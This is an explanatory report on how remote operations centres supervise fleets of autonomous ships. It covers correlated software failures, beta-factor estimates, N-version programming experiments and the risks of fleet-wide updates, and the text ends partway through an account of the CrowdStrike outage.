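# Remote operation of many autonomous ships: correlated failure and watchstander workload

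## What a remote operations centre does and who runs one today

A remote operations centre (ROC) is a place away from a ship, usually a room on shore, from which people can operate some or all of the ship's functions. The ships are autonomous to some degree, meaning that software steers them or manages their machinery for at least part of a voyage, while people on shore monitor the software and step in when it cannot handle a situation. Companies run ROCs today for seabed surveys, coastal surveillance and a few short cargo routes in Norway. Several of these companies want one small shore crew to oversee a whole fleet.

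### The basic terms

Most of the vocabulary comes from the *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)*, which the International Maritime Organization, the United Nations agency for shipping, brought into effect on a voluntary basis on 1 July 2026. The Code defines an autonomous ship (MASS) as one that "to a varying degree, can operate independently of human interaction". A ship with a crew aboard can meet this definition if software performs a function that the crew would otherwise perform, so an "autonomous" ship may or may not have people aboard. The Code also covers remote operation, in which people operate functions or systems from outside the ship.

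The watchstander is the person on duty in the centre, whom the Code calls a remote operator. The master has overall responsibility, and under the Code every autonomous ship has exactly one human master at all times. The master may work from the centre, but should be on board if anyone else is.

The operational envelope is the written description of a particular ship's capabilities and limits. It includes the sea area, traffic, weather, radio coverage, and the division of tasks between software and people. A ship can have a fault and still be within its envelope. If one camera fails and the remaining sensors suffice, the ship is in a "degraded state" and sails on. When it can no longer stay within the envelope, it should notify the watchstander and enter a fallback state, a condition that its designers defined and tested in advance, such as holding position or lying at anchor. If the ship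 cannot maintain its fallback state, contingency plans apply.

A fallback state does little more than give people time to respond. Someone still has to find out what went wrong and return the ship to normal operation, and with nobody aboard, that work starts with the watchstander.

### One ship through one watch

A small cargo ship that crosses a busy fjord with no crew needs a voyage plan before departure. Its autonomous navigation system, the software that can navigate the ship without human intervention under specified conditions, may receive the plan from shore or work one out itself. Either way, the Code bars the system from using the plan, or changing it later, until the master has checked and approved it.

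Once the ship is under way, the software makes most of the decisions. It combines data from radar, cameras, positioning receivers and other sensors into a picture of the surrounding traffic and water, predicts how that picture will change, and alters course or speed to avoid a collision or grounding. The same collision regulations apply as for any other ship. The software keeps to the planned route within preset limits, and can slow down for a ferry, for example, without anyone's approval. If circumstances call for a departure from the plan, it should alert the master, and it cannot adopt a new route without approval.

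*Towards Efficient Certification of Maritime Remote Operation Centers* (Neurohr, Saager and colleagues, 2025) traces the loop of information between a ship and its remote operation centre. The ship sends ashore data about its own condition and its software's model of the surroundings. Communication software at both ends handles the exchange. The control station turns the data into images, sounds and sometimes forces that the hand can feel. From these the watchstander forms a mental picture, decides what to do, and either sends a command back to the ship or talks to others, such as the harbour office, the vessel traffic service or another ship.

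The watchstander cannot see the ship's surroundings directly, so every decision depends on what the sensors detect and the link delivers. Neurohr and colleagues give the example of a display that shows outdated data without an adequate warning. The watchstander may then be steering by an old picture of the fjord, with no obvious sign of a fault. Under the Code, operators should rank their data in advance so that the most important data still gets through when the link's capacity drops.

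The detail shown on the screens depends on how many ships share them. In *Autonomous Technology Makes it Possible to be a Mariner*, Krogness describes displays that the Norwegian supplier Kongsberg Maritime and its partners are developing in the SEAMLESS project. In normal operation, the displays show only the most critical information about each ship, so that one crew can watch several ships. When a ship runs into difficulty, the system alerts the crew and the screens switch to the same kind of fuller view that operators now have of Reach Remote 1, an uncrewed survey vessel. The drawback is that the watchstander may know little about a ship until it needs help.

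For the actions open to a watchstander, Neurohr and colleagues use the four modes of ISO/TS 23860, an international vocabulary standard for autonomous ships.

| Mode | What the watchstander does | What steers the ship |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Watches the ship, its software and its surroundings for anything unusual | The software |
| Tactical control | Influences the software's decisions on one ship, for example on route or speed | The software |
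| Direct control | Operates the ship's functions and overrides the software, for example in a lock or at a berth | The watchstander |
| Strategic control | Gives an instruction to the entire fleet, for example a policy for saving fuel | The software on each ship |

Strategic control is the odd one out, since a single instruction reaches every ship, and so does a mistake in it.

A takeover is the step from autonomous running to direct control by a watchstander. Neurohr and colleagues use port entry as their example: the ship approaches an awkwardly shaped harbour under its own software, and the watchstander helps it to the berth, first by adjusting what the software does and then, if necessary, by controlling individual functions directly. Under the Code, the override should be simple, work immediately and not depend on the system it overrides. Only one place may control a ship at a time,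 with a clear indication at both ends of which place that is. The Code also calls for watchstanders to get "ample time and sufficient information" to understand the situation before they assume control. An engineer can make the switch instantaneous, but the time a watchstander needs depends partly on what else they were watching.

### Why owners want one crew for several ships

For a survey company, the savings from using a smaller vessel can be enough to justify taking the crew off. Reach Remote 1 is 24 metres long and does work that used to need a large offshore ship. Krogness says it cuts emissions by 90% and the crew requirement by 75%, but these figures come from an article centred on the firms and researchers who developed the technology, so they deserve some caution.

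A cargo ship cannot shrink in the same way because it has to carry the freight. Moving people ashore still allows a somewhat smaller ship, which uses less energy. But Håvard Nordahl of SINTEF Ocean, the Norwegian research institute that coordinated the technical side of the SEAMLESS demonstration, told Krogness that ships need to become more independent "so that one crew can oversee multiple vessels". An owner who moves each ship's navigator to a separate desk on shore still pays for as many hours of watchkeeping as before, plus the desk and the data link, and starts to save on watchkeepers only when one navigator takes on a second ship.

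Shore work might also ease the shortage of officers that worries the industry. Krogness cites a 2021 forecast by the shipping associations BIMCO and ICS of a shortfall of about 89,000 officers by 2026. From shore, each officer could cover more ships, and more people could take the job, including those who want to be home with their families and those who use a wheelchair.

The shortage does not necessarily lead to shared supervision. Baird Maritime's *Autonomous navigation system retrofit completed on Japanese ferry* reports that the passenger ferry *Olympia Dream Seto* received government certification for its autonomous system in December 2025. The Nippon Foundation leads the project because Japan's ageing and shrinking population threatens services on almost 300 remote island routes. The software is meant to reduce the workload of a crew that stays aboard, with monitoring and support from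 land.

Elsewhere, operators are beginning to oversee several vessels each instead of one, according to *Scaling the Uncrewed Fleet*, an industry commentary in Marine Technology News. The article also warns about cognitive overload.

When one watchstander looks after six ships, a software fault that affects all six can bring six calls to one desk instead of being handled by six separate crews. Ships that share a desk are also likely to share software, updates and communication links. According to Krogness, if several ships get into difficulty at the same time, responsibility passes to another remote crew. This works as long as another crew is free, which is less certain if that crew's ships run the same software.

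### Who runs a centre today

Nearly all public detail about working centres comes from the companies that run or equip them, often through trade outlets that repeat their announcements. The verb "oversee" needs particular care.

The best-documented case is the centre at Horten on the Oslofjord run by Massterly, a joint venture of Kongsberg Maritime and the shipping group Wilhelmsen. It serves three ships: the container ship *Yara Birkeland* and two electric cargo ferries, *Marit* and *Therese*, that shuttle between Horten and Moss for the food wholesaler ASKO. In May 2024 Kongsberg described Massterly's chief operating officer as having "full control" at a centre with three autonomous vessels to oversee, but there was not yet an approved arrangement for one person on shore to run all three. Workboat365's *Massterly Reaches Three-Vessel Remote Supervision Milestone* dates the current project's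 approval for shore-based operation of a single vessel to July 2025. Permission for two vessels per operator followed in October 2025, and a trial with three began in February 2026.

During the first shift of the 2026 trial, one technician, Kenneth Vestly, sat in the centre and coordinated with bridge teams aboard all three ships. Crew Mirror's *Massterly Achieves Simultaneous Supervision of Three Ships from Shore* gives the project's name as "Chief-to-Shore", and only the chief engineer's job has moved ashore. By July 2026, Krogness reports, three ships were sailing without a chief engineer aboard while one on shore looked after them all. A supervision ratio, meaning the number of ships assigned to one watchstander, of three to one therefore exists in practice, but only for machinery. Keeping three ships clear of other traffic is a different task, and no one on shore does it for these ships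 yet.

The crews aboard have become smaller. *Yara Birkeland* started with five people and had three by the time of Kongsberg's article, with plans to drop to two once the technician moved ashore. *Marit* had two aboard in July 2026 and was awaiting final approval to sail with none. The partners want permission to move the navigator ashore next and the captain last. That order fits the Code, under which the master should stay aboard as long as anyone else does. In late May 2026 the SEAMLESS partners also demonstrated on the Oslofjord that a crew could manage several vessels as a single fleet. Krogness gives no figures from the exercise, and a demonstration for customers and regulators is a weaker test than a winter of regular service. Massterly's project coordinator expected the technology to be the hard part, but found that procedures and trust between the teams at sea and on shore were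 harder.

Reach Subsea, a Norwegian survey company, has gone further in one respect by sailing its vessels with no one aboard. Fenstad (2026) reports in *Reach måtte bevise at de hadde kontroll uten folk om bord* that its first two uncrewed vessels now sail in the North Sea and in Australian waters. The company first had to convince the authorities that its control was at least as good as on a crewed vessel. The energy company Equinor has awarded three contracts that should fill most of Reach Remote 1's capacity in the second and third quarters of 2026, according to Marine Technology News' *Reach Subsea Secures Equinor Contracts for Uncrewed Vessel Operations* (2026). Baird Maritime's *Reach Subsea awarded two contracts for uncrewed vessel operations in Norway* adds that the vessel has already worked inside offshore safety zones.

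None of these accounts gives a supervision ratio for Reach. Krogness's figure of a 75% cut in crew hints at several people per vessel rather than several vessels per person, because the remaining quarter must be on shore if nobody is aboard. Some of those people presumably run the survey equipment, not the ship.

Ocean Infinity comes closest to what owners have in mind. *Operating Without People at Sea Doesn't Mean Operating Without People* (Haagensen, 2026), written by a company executive, describes coastal surveillance in the Middle East in which several vessels, which may have nobody aboard, can operate at once under one centre on shore. The full article, which MarineLink also carried, refers to "a small onshore team" and says that data flows, processes and decision-making must support the necessary level of awareness. It does not give the size of the team or the number of vessels, so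 readers cannot calculate the ratio of staff to vessels. On the company's large survey ships, a reduced crew stays aboard while specialists on shore control some of the equipment. The company plans to go further, and CNA's *MPA, Ocean Infinity to trial autonomous and remote marine operations* (2026) announced trials with Singapore's port authority in August 2026.

OMS Group, whose survey unit maps routes for subsea cables, opened a centre in Singapore in September 2026. *OMS Group Opens Remote Operations Centre in Singapore* (MarineLink, 2026), the company's own announcement, says that it employs certified master mariners to pilot its uncrewed vessels and keeps a continuous watch. The announcement mentions a growing fleet without giving its size, and describes the deployment of several vessels at different locations as still to come. The Dutch survey company Fugro also works with uncrewed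 vessels and shore centres, but its supervision ratio is best treated as unknown.

None of these accounts documents a case of one navigator alone in charge of several uncrewed ships in regular service. Ocean Infinity may operate this way, but it has not published the numbers.

### An illustrative fleet

Because real centres publish so little, this report uses an invented fleet to quantify the problem. It assumes that one centre runs eighteen uncrewed cargo ships, all with the same make of navigation software, and that three watchstanders are on duty at any time, each responsible for six ships. That is double the ratio that Massterly's shore engineer now handles, and these watchstanders oversee navigation as well as machinery. However, MUNIN, a European research project on uncrewed merchant ships, also estimated six ships per operator.

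With a navigator on every bridge, eighteen ships need at least eighteen people on watch at any hour. The centre has three watchstanders, each responsible for six ships. If a watchstander divides attention evenly, each ship gets ten minutes in the hour. If one ship needs a takeover that occupies its watchstander completely, the other two can share that person's five remaining ships, leaving one with eight ships and the other with nine.

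## Why one software fault can affect a whole fleet

The illustrative centre can handle one takeover because the other seventeen ships operate by themselves. But all eighteen run the same navigation software, so a design fault in it is on every ship. If that fault disables several ships, the result is a common-cause failure, in which several ships or systems fail from one shared cause.

### Why a second copy gives no protection

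Ships carry spares for most important equipment. If a pump and its spare each have a one-in-a-hundred chance of failing on a voyage, both will fail on about one voyage in 10,000, provided that the two failures are unrelated. That is often a fair assumption for failures caused by wear. A program, by contrast, fails when it meets a situation that its designers handled wrongly, so a second computer running the same program with the same inputs will make the same mistake at the same moment. In *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, a NASA group under David Eckhardt noted that the independence engineers accept for physical wear does not carry over directly to design faults.

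Some of the best public examples come from dynamic positioning, the computer control of thrusters that keeps a vessel in one place. An uncrewed ship whose fallback state is to hold position needs much the same technology. *Computer-based systems on ships and offshore vessels* (Skjetne and Sørensen, 2004) draws on incident files from the trade association IMCA, contractors and the oil company Statoil. In one case, a vessel was passing a pipe to a platform when its first control console crashed. Control did not switch over automatically, so the crew had to force the switch to the second console. That console also crashed when the operator opened a display called the Motion Page. The crew took manual control and moved clear. The supplier later found that only the graphics had failed on the first console, and advised operators to leave the Motion Page closed until the other console had restarted.

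IMCA said of its 2001 incidents that computer hardware problems generally caused a vessel to lose time, while software problems caused it to lose position. It found this unsurprising, "since hardware is redundant but the software is not".

Two computers can also fail together because they share equipment outside the program. On 4 July 2002, a pipelaying vessel in the North Sea lost both positioning computers when a communication network failed, and it moved 350 metres off the pipeline route before the crew regained control. Skjetne and Sørensen also describe a possible installation mistake in which one gyrocompass corrects several position-reference systems that should back each other up.

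Case studies by Eriksen (2021), in *Autonomous Ships from the Perspective of Operation and Maintenance*, found that adding redundant machinery can greatly reduce the chance of failure on an uncrewed ship, but that dependent failures limit the gain.

On a conventional ship, the crew is another backup, and it shares no code with the computers. Eriksen examined 481 near-misses and found that 87% were discovered because people were present. Most of the near-misses concerned fire or flooding, and people write the reports, so the figure may overstate their role. Still, removing the crew removes the backup that differs most from the software.

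### What the ships share

The most obvious component the ships share is their collision-avoidance logic. If its designers misread a rule for a three-way crossing, every ship in the fleet will handle that crossing wrongly.

The perception model is harder to inspect because engineers cannot trace its mistakes to a faulty line of code. It is typically a neural network trained on example images to recognise boats, buoys and other objects. Every ship carries the same network, so every ship has the same blind spots. If the training images included few low, dark barges, the whole fleet may overlook such barges.

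Ships also load the same chart data and often the same configuration files, which hold settings such as alarm limits and sensor corrections. One unsuitable setting can disable several backups at once. Skjetne and Sørensen describe a drill ship on which someone, following an earlier recommendation, had narrowed the limit for accepting position readings. The narrower limit suited low to moderate seas, but then a series of large waves pushed the ship off position. Every position reference differed from the computer's prediction by more than the limit, so the computer rejected them all and had to estimate the ship's position without them. If a fleet manager had sent the same recommendation to eighteen ships, each ship that followed it would have been vulnerable to the same failure.

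The whole fleet relies on the centre's software, even if the ships differ. A fault in the centre's alarm display, for example, can hide trouble on all eighteen ships.

Even the fallback can contain a shared fault. A diving vessel in the same collection had a fail-safe function that should have made its thrusters safe after a failure, but a design error caused it to give full power instead. Skjetne and Sørensen add that fail-safe functions have also produced full thrust ahead on shuttle tankers. If a fleet relies on one fallback design, getting that design right is therefore more important than getting anything else right.

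Dittmann and Blanke (2022), in *Risk mitigation by design of autonomous maritime automation systems*, point out that traditional marine automation systems differ from vendor to vendor, and that this incompatibility hinders the spread of computer viruses. One-off designs also make common attack tools less effective. Ships lose this accidental protection as they adopt similar operating systems and programming languages and connect their systems to networks.

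### Together or one after another

A shared fault can go unnoticed for years until something triggers it. The ships fail simultaneously if they share the trigger, such as a date that the software mishandles or a message from shore. If the trigger is local, such as a rare encounter at sea, the failure repeats across the fleet, affecting each ship only when it meets that situation.

The same shared item can produce either pattern, as these invented examples illustrate.

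| Shared item | Fault | Trigger | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock code | Mishandles 29 February | The date | Simultaneous |
| Chart data | A damaged record crashes the chart reader | All ships load the new edition | Simultaneous |
| Chart data | A shoal is missing | A ship reaches the place | Repeated |
| Collision-avoidance logic | Turns the wrong way between two ferries | A rare encounter | Repeated |
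| Configuration file | A limit is too narrow for heavy seas | A storm | Repeated, but close together if the ships share the weather |
| Centre's software | Sends a wrong speed limit | A message to the fleet | Simultaneous |

When the same fault affects ships one after another, the first failure gives some warning. The centre may have weeks to forbid the manoeuvre that triggered it or to keep the other ships away from the place where it happened. But someone first has to recognise that the fault is in the shared program, which is difficult if a restart makes the symptom disappear.

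One of the IMCA cases has this pattern. A vessel was working less than 500 metres from a floating production ship when its positioning computer froze. It sent no commands to the thrusters and raised no alarm, and the crew could not switch to the standby. They used hand levers, then cut power to the frozen computer, and the standby took over. IMCA commented that the same thing had happened on other vessels and that new software was available.

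Rare situations also occur more often in a large fleet. An encounter that one ship has once in ten years will happen about every seven months in a fleet of eighteen.

### What the accident record confirms

The positioning incidents are old and involve crewed vessels, but few other public records are as detailed. IMCA attributed 19% of the most serious losses of position in 2000 to computers, and 33% in 2001. The number attributed to computers was about seven in each year, while the total fell from 36 to 21. The category also covers more than programming errors, since an investigator may blame the software for a situation it was never designed to handle. Marine Cybernetics, which prepared Skjetne and Sørensen's report, had developed a testing service for such systems and so had a commercial reason to stress the problem.

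The most violent case in the collection occurred in 1999 at Gullfaks A, a platform in the North Sea. A vessel was leaving when its joystick stopped responding. The crew returned it to automatic positioning, and its thrusters drove it into the platform, although the position they had set was ten metres further away. The mast broke off and fell on the deck. Skjetne and Sørensen give no root cause, so although the control failure is confirmed, it may not have been a software fault.

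Dittmann and Blanke argue that software design flaws cause many accidents, although nobody classifies them that way. They explain that most test standards date from the era of electromechanical equipment and do not suit complex computer systems. The explanation is plausible, but they do not give a count of such accidents.

The best-known case involving uncrewed vessels is a US Navy trial off California in July 2025. Reuters reported on 20 August 2025 that one drone boat stalled and, while officials tried to fix a software glitch, another hit its starboard side, vaulted over the deck and landed back in the water. Two rival companies, Saronic and BlackSea Technologies, had built the boats. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) describes a video in which one boat lies motionless as the other approaches at high speed.

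The video shows that the boats collided, but it does not show that both failed for the same reason. A glitch could explain why one boat stopped, but there must be another reason the other did not steer around it.

None of these cases shows a single fault disabling a whole fleet at once. Few fleets have yet been large and uniform enough for that to happen, so an estimate of the danger has to start from assumptions.

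### A calculation for eighteen ships

Reliability engineers often use the beta-factor model for common-cause failures. Let λ be the rate at which one ship fails from any cause, and β the share of that rate due to causes that hit all ships together. Each ship fails independently at a rate of (1 − β)λ, and the whole fleet fails together at a rate of βλ.

In the illustrative fleet, each ship fails once per 1,000 hours, and β is 10%. A failure means that the ship needs help from shore. Both figures are invented.

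The shared cause then strikes once per 10,000 hours. All eighteen ships fail together about once in 14 months.

Independent failures rarely coincide. Each ship has a 0.0009 chance of an independent failure in any hour, so the chance that three particular ships all fail in the same hour is 0.0009³. There are 816 ways to choose three ships from eighteen, so the chance for the fleet is about 6 in 10 million per hour. At that rate, three independent failures occur in the same hour about once in 190 years.

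| | No shared cause (β = 0) | β = 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Failures of one ship in 10,000 hours | 10 | 10 |
| Ship failures across the fleet in 10,000 hours | 180 | 180 |
| Separate events behind those failures | About 180 | About 163 |
| Three independent failures in the same hour | Once in 140 years | Once in 190 years |
| All eighteen ships at once | Practically never | Once in 14 months |

The first two rows can mislead because the shared cause changes neither the failure rate an inspector finds by checking ships one at a time nor the total a manager gets by adding up a year's failures. The shared cause even reduces the number of separate events, but eighteen of the failures now happen together.

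Even with a much smaller β of 1%, the whole fleet still fails about once in 11 years. Fleet-wide failures become as rare as three independent failures in the same hour only when β falls to roughly 0.08%.

For software, these numbers give only a sense of scale. The model assumes that failures occur randomly at a constant average rate, but a fault triggered by 29 February causes no failures for years and then is certain to cause one on that day.

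The model also includes only two outcomes, a fault that affects one ship or a fault that affects all of them. A real trigger may affect only some of the ships, such as five that had already loaded a new chart or seven in the same storm.

If eighteen ships run the same program, they share every design fault in it. β measures how often they also share the trigger. A manager who estimates β from past logs will probably count repeated failures as independent because they happened on different days, so the estimate will look reassuringly low even though one fault caused them all. The failures are also not independent in the ordinary sense, since the first one changes what people do with the remaining ships.

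In *Maritime Autonomy and Safety at Sea*, Rajabally and Wylie doubt that anyone can quantify software failure rates, partly because human errors can enter at any stage from the first requirements onwards. The problem is worse for ships, as Dittmann and Blanke observe, because yards build few identical vessels each year and failure data from comparable conditions are scarce. One alternative to estimating likelihood is a risk tool, described by Rajabally and Wylie, that the classification society DNV developed for the European Maritime Safety Agency. Assessors using it compare the severity of a failure with the effectiveness of the measures against it. This approach seems more honest for a fleet-wide fault, although it gives an owner no indication of how soon to expect one.

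### Do separately written programs fail separately?

An owner could try to lower β by equipping ships with programs written by different teams. Engineers have long used this idea within single systems, where it is called N-version programming. Several teams each write a program from the same specification, and the computer runs all the versions and uses the majority answer. How well this works depends on whether the teams make different mistakes.

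In the classic test, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson asked students at two American universities to write a small missile-defence program. The program had to decide whether to launch an interceptor, based on simulated radar reflections and a set of geometric conditions. The students worked separately and produced 27 versions in Pascal. Each version had to pass its own set of 200 acceptance tests, so that the tests would not filter out the same faults from every version. The researchers then ran all 27 versions on one million random inputs and compared the results with those of a carefully checked reference program. A version failed on an input if any of its 241 outputs differed from the reference.

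Individually the programs were very good. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 gave correct results on more than 99.9% of the inputs.

To test independence, the researchers used each program's own failure rate. If the 27 programs fail independently at rates p₁ to p₂₇, the chance that none fails on a given input is the product of all the terms (1 − p). Subtracting both that product and the chance that exactly one program fails from 1 gives the chance that two or more fail together. *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), on the software-engineering blog *Shape of code*, gives an expected 127 shared failures in a million inputs, but the experiment produced 1,255. The gap was about 100 standard deviations, while 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% level. On two inputs, eight programs failed together.

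Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact mathematics but can give the wrong answer when a computer rounds the numbers. More than one student checked whether three points lay on a straight line but forgot the case where the angle between them is 180 degrees. About half of the faults appeared in two or more programs, and in the preliminary analysis every shared fault appeared in programs from both universities.

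The experiment resembles a fleet of ships in its inputs as well as its radar geometry. Every program received the same input, as ships do when one message or chart edition reaches the whole fleet. Two ships rarely face the same encounter in the same hour, so a local trigger is less likely to affect them together.

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students objected that the experiment's programming was casual, its testing inadequate and its problem too small. They argued that a disciplined process would have removed most of the faults. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* is partisan, but its main points are strong. The critics had not published a statistical test of independence from their own experiment. Where they had reported failure rates, their earlier programs were less reliable than the students'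 programs in the disputed experiment. Eckhardt's NASA group, which included one of the critics, had also rejected independence after testing 20 programs from four universities, written by a method close to the one the critics favoured.

In Knight and Leveson's data, groups of three versions had an average failure rate of about 0.00004, against 0.0007 for single versions. Combining versions therefore cut failures by a factor of between 15 and 20, and Knight and Leveson never claimed that using different versions was useless. *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*, a later paper by Cai, Lyu and Vouk, one of whom was among the critics, still called the correlation of faults "a debatable topic". The evidence seems to support Knight and Leveson's view that independence cannot be taken for granted, but the benefit that remains without it varies from one experiment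 to the next.

### Shared errors among machine-learning models

AI coding agents, which are language models with tools for writing and testing code, have made the experiment easier to repeat. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the original specification to such agents. They used 23 models and three programming languages. Of the 69 programs, 48 passed the acceptance tests and were then tested on a million inputs.

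*Reliability via N-version programming* reports that two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, when about 115 would be expected if they failed independently. Changing the programming language made little difference. Within each language, there were between 424 and 426 shared failures, compared with the 6, 57 and 6 expected. Many of the failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. Knight and Leveson's earlier experiment also found more shared failures than independence predicts, but they did not blame the specification for the common faults.

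Majority voting among three programs still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131 per million inputs. More than two-thirds of the possible groups of three never failed. Ron and colleagues call this strong evidence for the method. The gain is real, but the average would have fallen below one per million if the programs had failed independently.

A broader test found a smaller benefit. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested twelve language models on 224 programming problems in five languages. Voting among five programs raised the average share of fully correct solutions from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. When all the programs came from one model, that share of the expected gain fell below 30%. The choice of model mattered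 much more than the programming language or the wording of the request. For a shipowner, this suggests that two navigation programs from different suppliers may be less independent than they appear if the same AI model wrote much of both.

These experiments tested models that write code, so the percentages may not hold for the networks that recognise boats in camera images. The mechanism could well be similar, since two suppliers may train on the same public images or have equally few pictures of a rare vessel. Until someone compares ship perception models on the same difficult scenes, an owner has no good basis for assuming that a second supplier's model will detect what the first one misses.

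### One program or several

Suppose the illustrative fleet used three different navigation programs, each on six ships. If every program kept the same λ and β, and no cause affected more than one program, six ships would fail together instead of eighteen, but this would happen three times as often. Each program would have such a failure once per 10,000 hours, so one would occur somewhere in the fleet about every four and a half months. The total number of ship failures would not change. The change helps only if the centre can handle six ships at once, and it would help more if each watchstander had two ships of each type instead of six of the same. Knight and Leveson's result suggests the benefit would be smaller, because some causes would still affect all three programs.

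The drawbacks are more certain. Each program needs its own tests and technical support, and each accumulates operating hours more slowly. If all eighteen ships sail continuously, they accumulate about 158,000 ship-hours a year. If they all run the same program, a fault that occurs once in 100,000 ship-hours first appears after seven or eight months on average. With a third of the fleet on each program, the same kind of fault takes nearly two years to appear.

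A mixed fleet also makes work harder for the people on watch, who have to learn three sets of alarms and remember that one ship slows down for a ferry where another turns. Dittmann and Blanke list confusion about modes and "surprises" from automation among the new risks of sharing control with software. Differences between ships create more opportunities for both, especially during a hurried takeover.

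Each ship can have some internal diversity at a lower cost. In Dittmann and Blanke's design for a harbour ferry, the software compares the coastline on radar with the coastline on the chart, and can reject a false satellite position when the two disagree. The sensors use different physical principles, so they are less likely to fail in the same way, but the program that combines them is still a common point of failure. The fallback and the manual override are better candidates for separate code because they have simpler jobs than the navigation system, which makes a second design cheaper to write and easier to test.

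The strongest argument for a uniform fleet is that one correction can repair every ship. When a fault appears on one ship, engineers can correct it once and update all eighteen, including the seventeen that have not yet met the conditions that trigger it. In a mixed fleet, they must check whether the other programs contain the same fault and correct each affected program separately. A shared fix greatly reduces the risk of repeated failures, provided that the update does not introduce a new fault. It cannot prevent a simultaneous failure, because all eighteen ships fail before anyone has seen the fault.

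For a fleet of this size, one navigation program with a separately designed fallback seems better than three complete navigation programs. Three would make more sense for a much larger fleet, where each could still accumulate operating experience quickly.

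## How updates are sent to a fleet and how they go wrong

An update can fix a fault on all eighteen ships of the illustrative fleet in one night, but it can also introduce a new fault on all of them. BIMCO has seen ships suffer complete blackouts and radar malfunctions after unforeseen problems with an update, according to Offshore Energy's *BIMCO, CIRM Propose Software Maintenance Standard for Shipping*. The article names no ships and gives no count, so it is unclear how common such cases are. The ships presumably had crews aboard to deal with the problems, a backup that an uncrewed ship lacks.

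### From the supplier to the ship

IACS's *Computer-based systems* (2023), usually called UR E22, contains the most detailed maritime rules for this process. IACS is an association of classification societies, which inspect ships and certify that they meet technical rules. Under UR E22, an update begins with an impact analysis, in which engineers work out how critical the change is, which tests it needs and who has to approve it. This analysis determines how thoroughly they carry out the remaining steps, so a mistake in it weakens all of them. For example, if an engineer regards a new alarm limit as trivial, the supplier may skip the test that would have shown its effect.

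The supplier then builds the new version, gives it a unique number and stores the master files from which every ship's copy is made. An intruder who alters those files can reach the whole fleet through its normal updates. A digital signature confirms only that the file came from the supplier and that nobody changed it after it was signed. If the intruder altered the file before the supplier signed it, the signature will be genuine and the ships will accept the file. UR E22 requires clear rules on who may handle the master files and how to protect them, but an owner cannot easily check that a supplier follows those rules.

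The next step is testing, often on a simulator that imitates the ship, its sensors and the surrounding traffic. A simulator can repeat a known situation thousands of times, but it will not produce one that nobody thought of. Skjetne and Sørensen observed in 2004 that marine tests had traditionally covered failures of single components, while many incidents involved several failures in sequence. They also listed poor revision control of upgrades and a lack of quality checks when someone reprogrammed a system after delivery. Practice may have improved since then. Whoever approves the update probably relies on the supplier's test reports, so they are likely to miss any defect that the tests missed.

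After approval, the centre sends the update over the data link, or a technician brings it aboard in port. A dropped link can leave part of a file on the ship, so the ship's software should install only complete files. A ship out of coverage may miss the update, leaving the fleet on mixed versions. If the navigation program, the perception model, the chart data and the settings can each be old or new, a ship can have any of 16 combinations, and the supplier may have tested only two.

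A power cut halfway through installation can leave a computer with some old files and some new ones. A common protection is to write the new version to a separate part of the storage, check it there, and only then switch to it. Under the International Maritime Organization's Code, technicians should be able to isolate a system safely before working on it, and should have time to reboot it afterwards. For an uncrewed ship, this is a reason to install updates at berth rather than in the middle of a crossing.

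The ships and the centre also have to interpret each other's messages the same way. If a new version reports speed in metres per second while the centre still expects knots, a ship making 19 knots will appear on the screen to be making about 10. The Code calls for compatibility tests whenever a control station receives an update. If the owner updates the ships gradually, the centre must handle both versions for weeks, so it makes sense to update the centre first, with software that can read both. Updating one desk at a time would leave the other two watchstanders with working screens if the new version fails.

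### Restart, check and rollback

An update that needs a restart can expose problems unrelated to the update. *Industry software maintenance standard*, a BIMCO presentation by Aron Sørensen (2018), describes a ship that blacked out in 2013 during a repair to a cooling-water valve, with no update involved. Afterwards, the computer that controlled the main engine could not load one of its software components. The crew restarted it several times but got the same error. The engine kept running, but they could no longer operate it from that computer.

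If a ship has two computers, an owner who updates them one at a time, instead of together, can find out whether the first will restart while the second still works. In one of the positioning incidents that Skjetne and Sørensen collected, a vessel was inspecting pipes close to a rig when one computer raised an alarm. Control passed to the other computer, which lost its connection to the bridge, and the vessel drifted off. The crew took manual control and moved clear. Afterwards one computer restarted, but the other at first did not.

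Once the system is running, UR E22 requires a check on board that the new function does what its designers intended, and a regression test to show that nothing else has become worse. At a berth, a technician can confirm that the radar picture appears and the rudder responds, but no one can test there whether the ship will still give way correctly to two ferries.

If an update fails, the remedy is a rollback, a return to the previous version. UR E22 requires that rollback be possible and that someone analyse each one to find its root cause. A rollback can still fail at sea if the new version has converted stored data into a format the old version cannot read, if the centre has stopped supporting the old version, or if the broken computer is the one that has to receive the rollback command. A small separate program can help by counting failed restarts and restoring the old version without instructions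 from shore, provided the update did not replace that program too.

### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

The best public account of a failed mass update comes from office computing. Falcon, a program made by the security company CrowdStrike, runs a "sensor" on each customer's computer to detect attacks. On 19 July 2024, a faulty update affected 8.5 million Windows devices and disrupted airlines, banks, media and healthcare, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CrowdStrike Shares How a Rapid Response Content Update Caused Global Outage* (2024).

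CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes two kinds of update. New versions of the sensor's code went first to CrowdStrike's own computers, then to early adopters and then to everyone else. Customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. Detection rules, which the company classed as configuration data, went out without these stages because CrowdStrike wanted to respond quickly to new attacks.

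The fault had been on customers' computers since February. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces it to sensor version 7.11, which introduced a type of rule with 21 fields, although the code supplied only 20 values to compare with them. The first rules of this type had a wildcard, which matches anything, in the last field, so the sensor never tried to read the missing value. One of the rules sent on 19 July had a specific value to match in that field. The sensor tried to read a 21st item from a list of 20, reached memory beyond the end of the list and crashed Windows.

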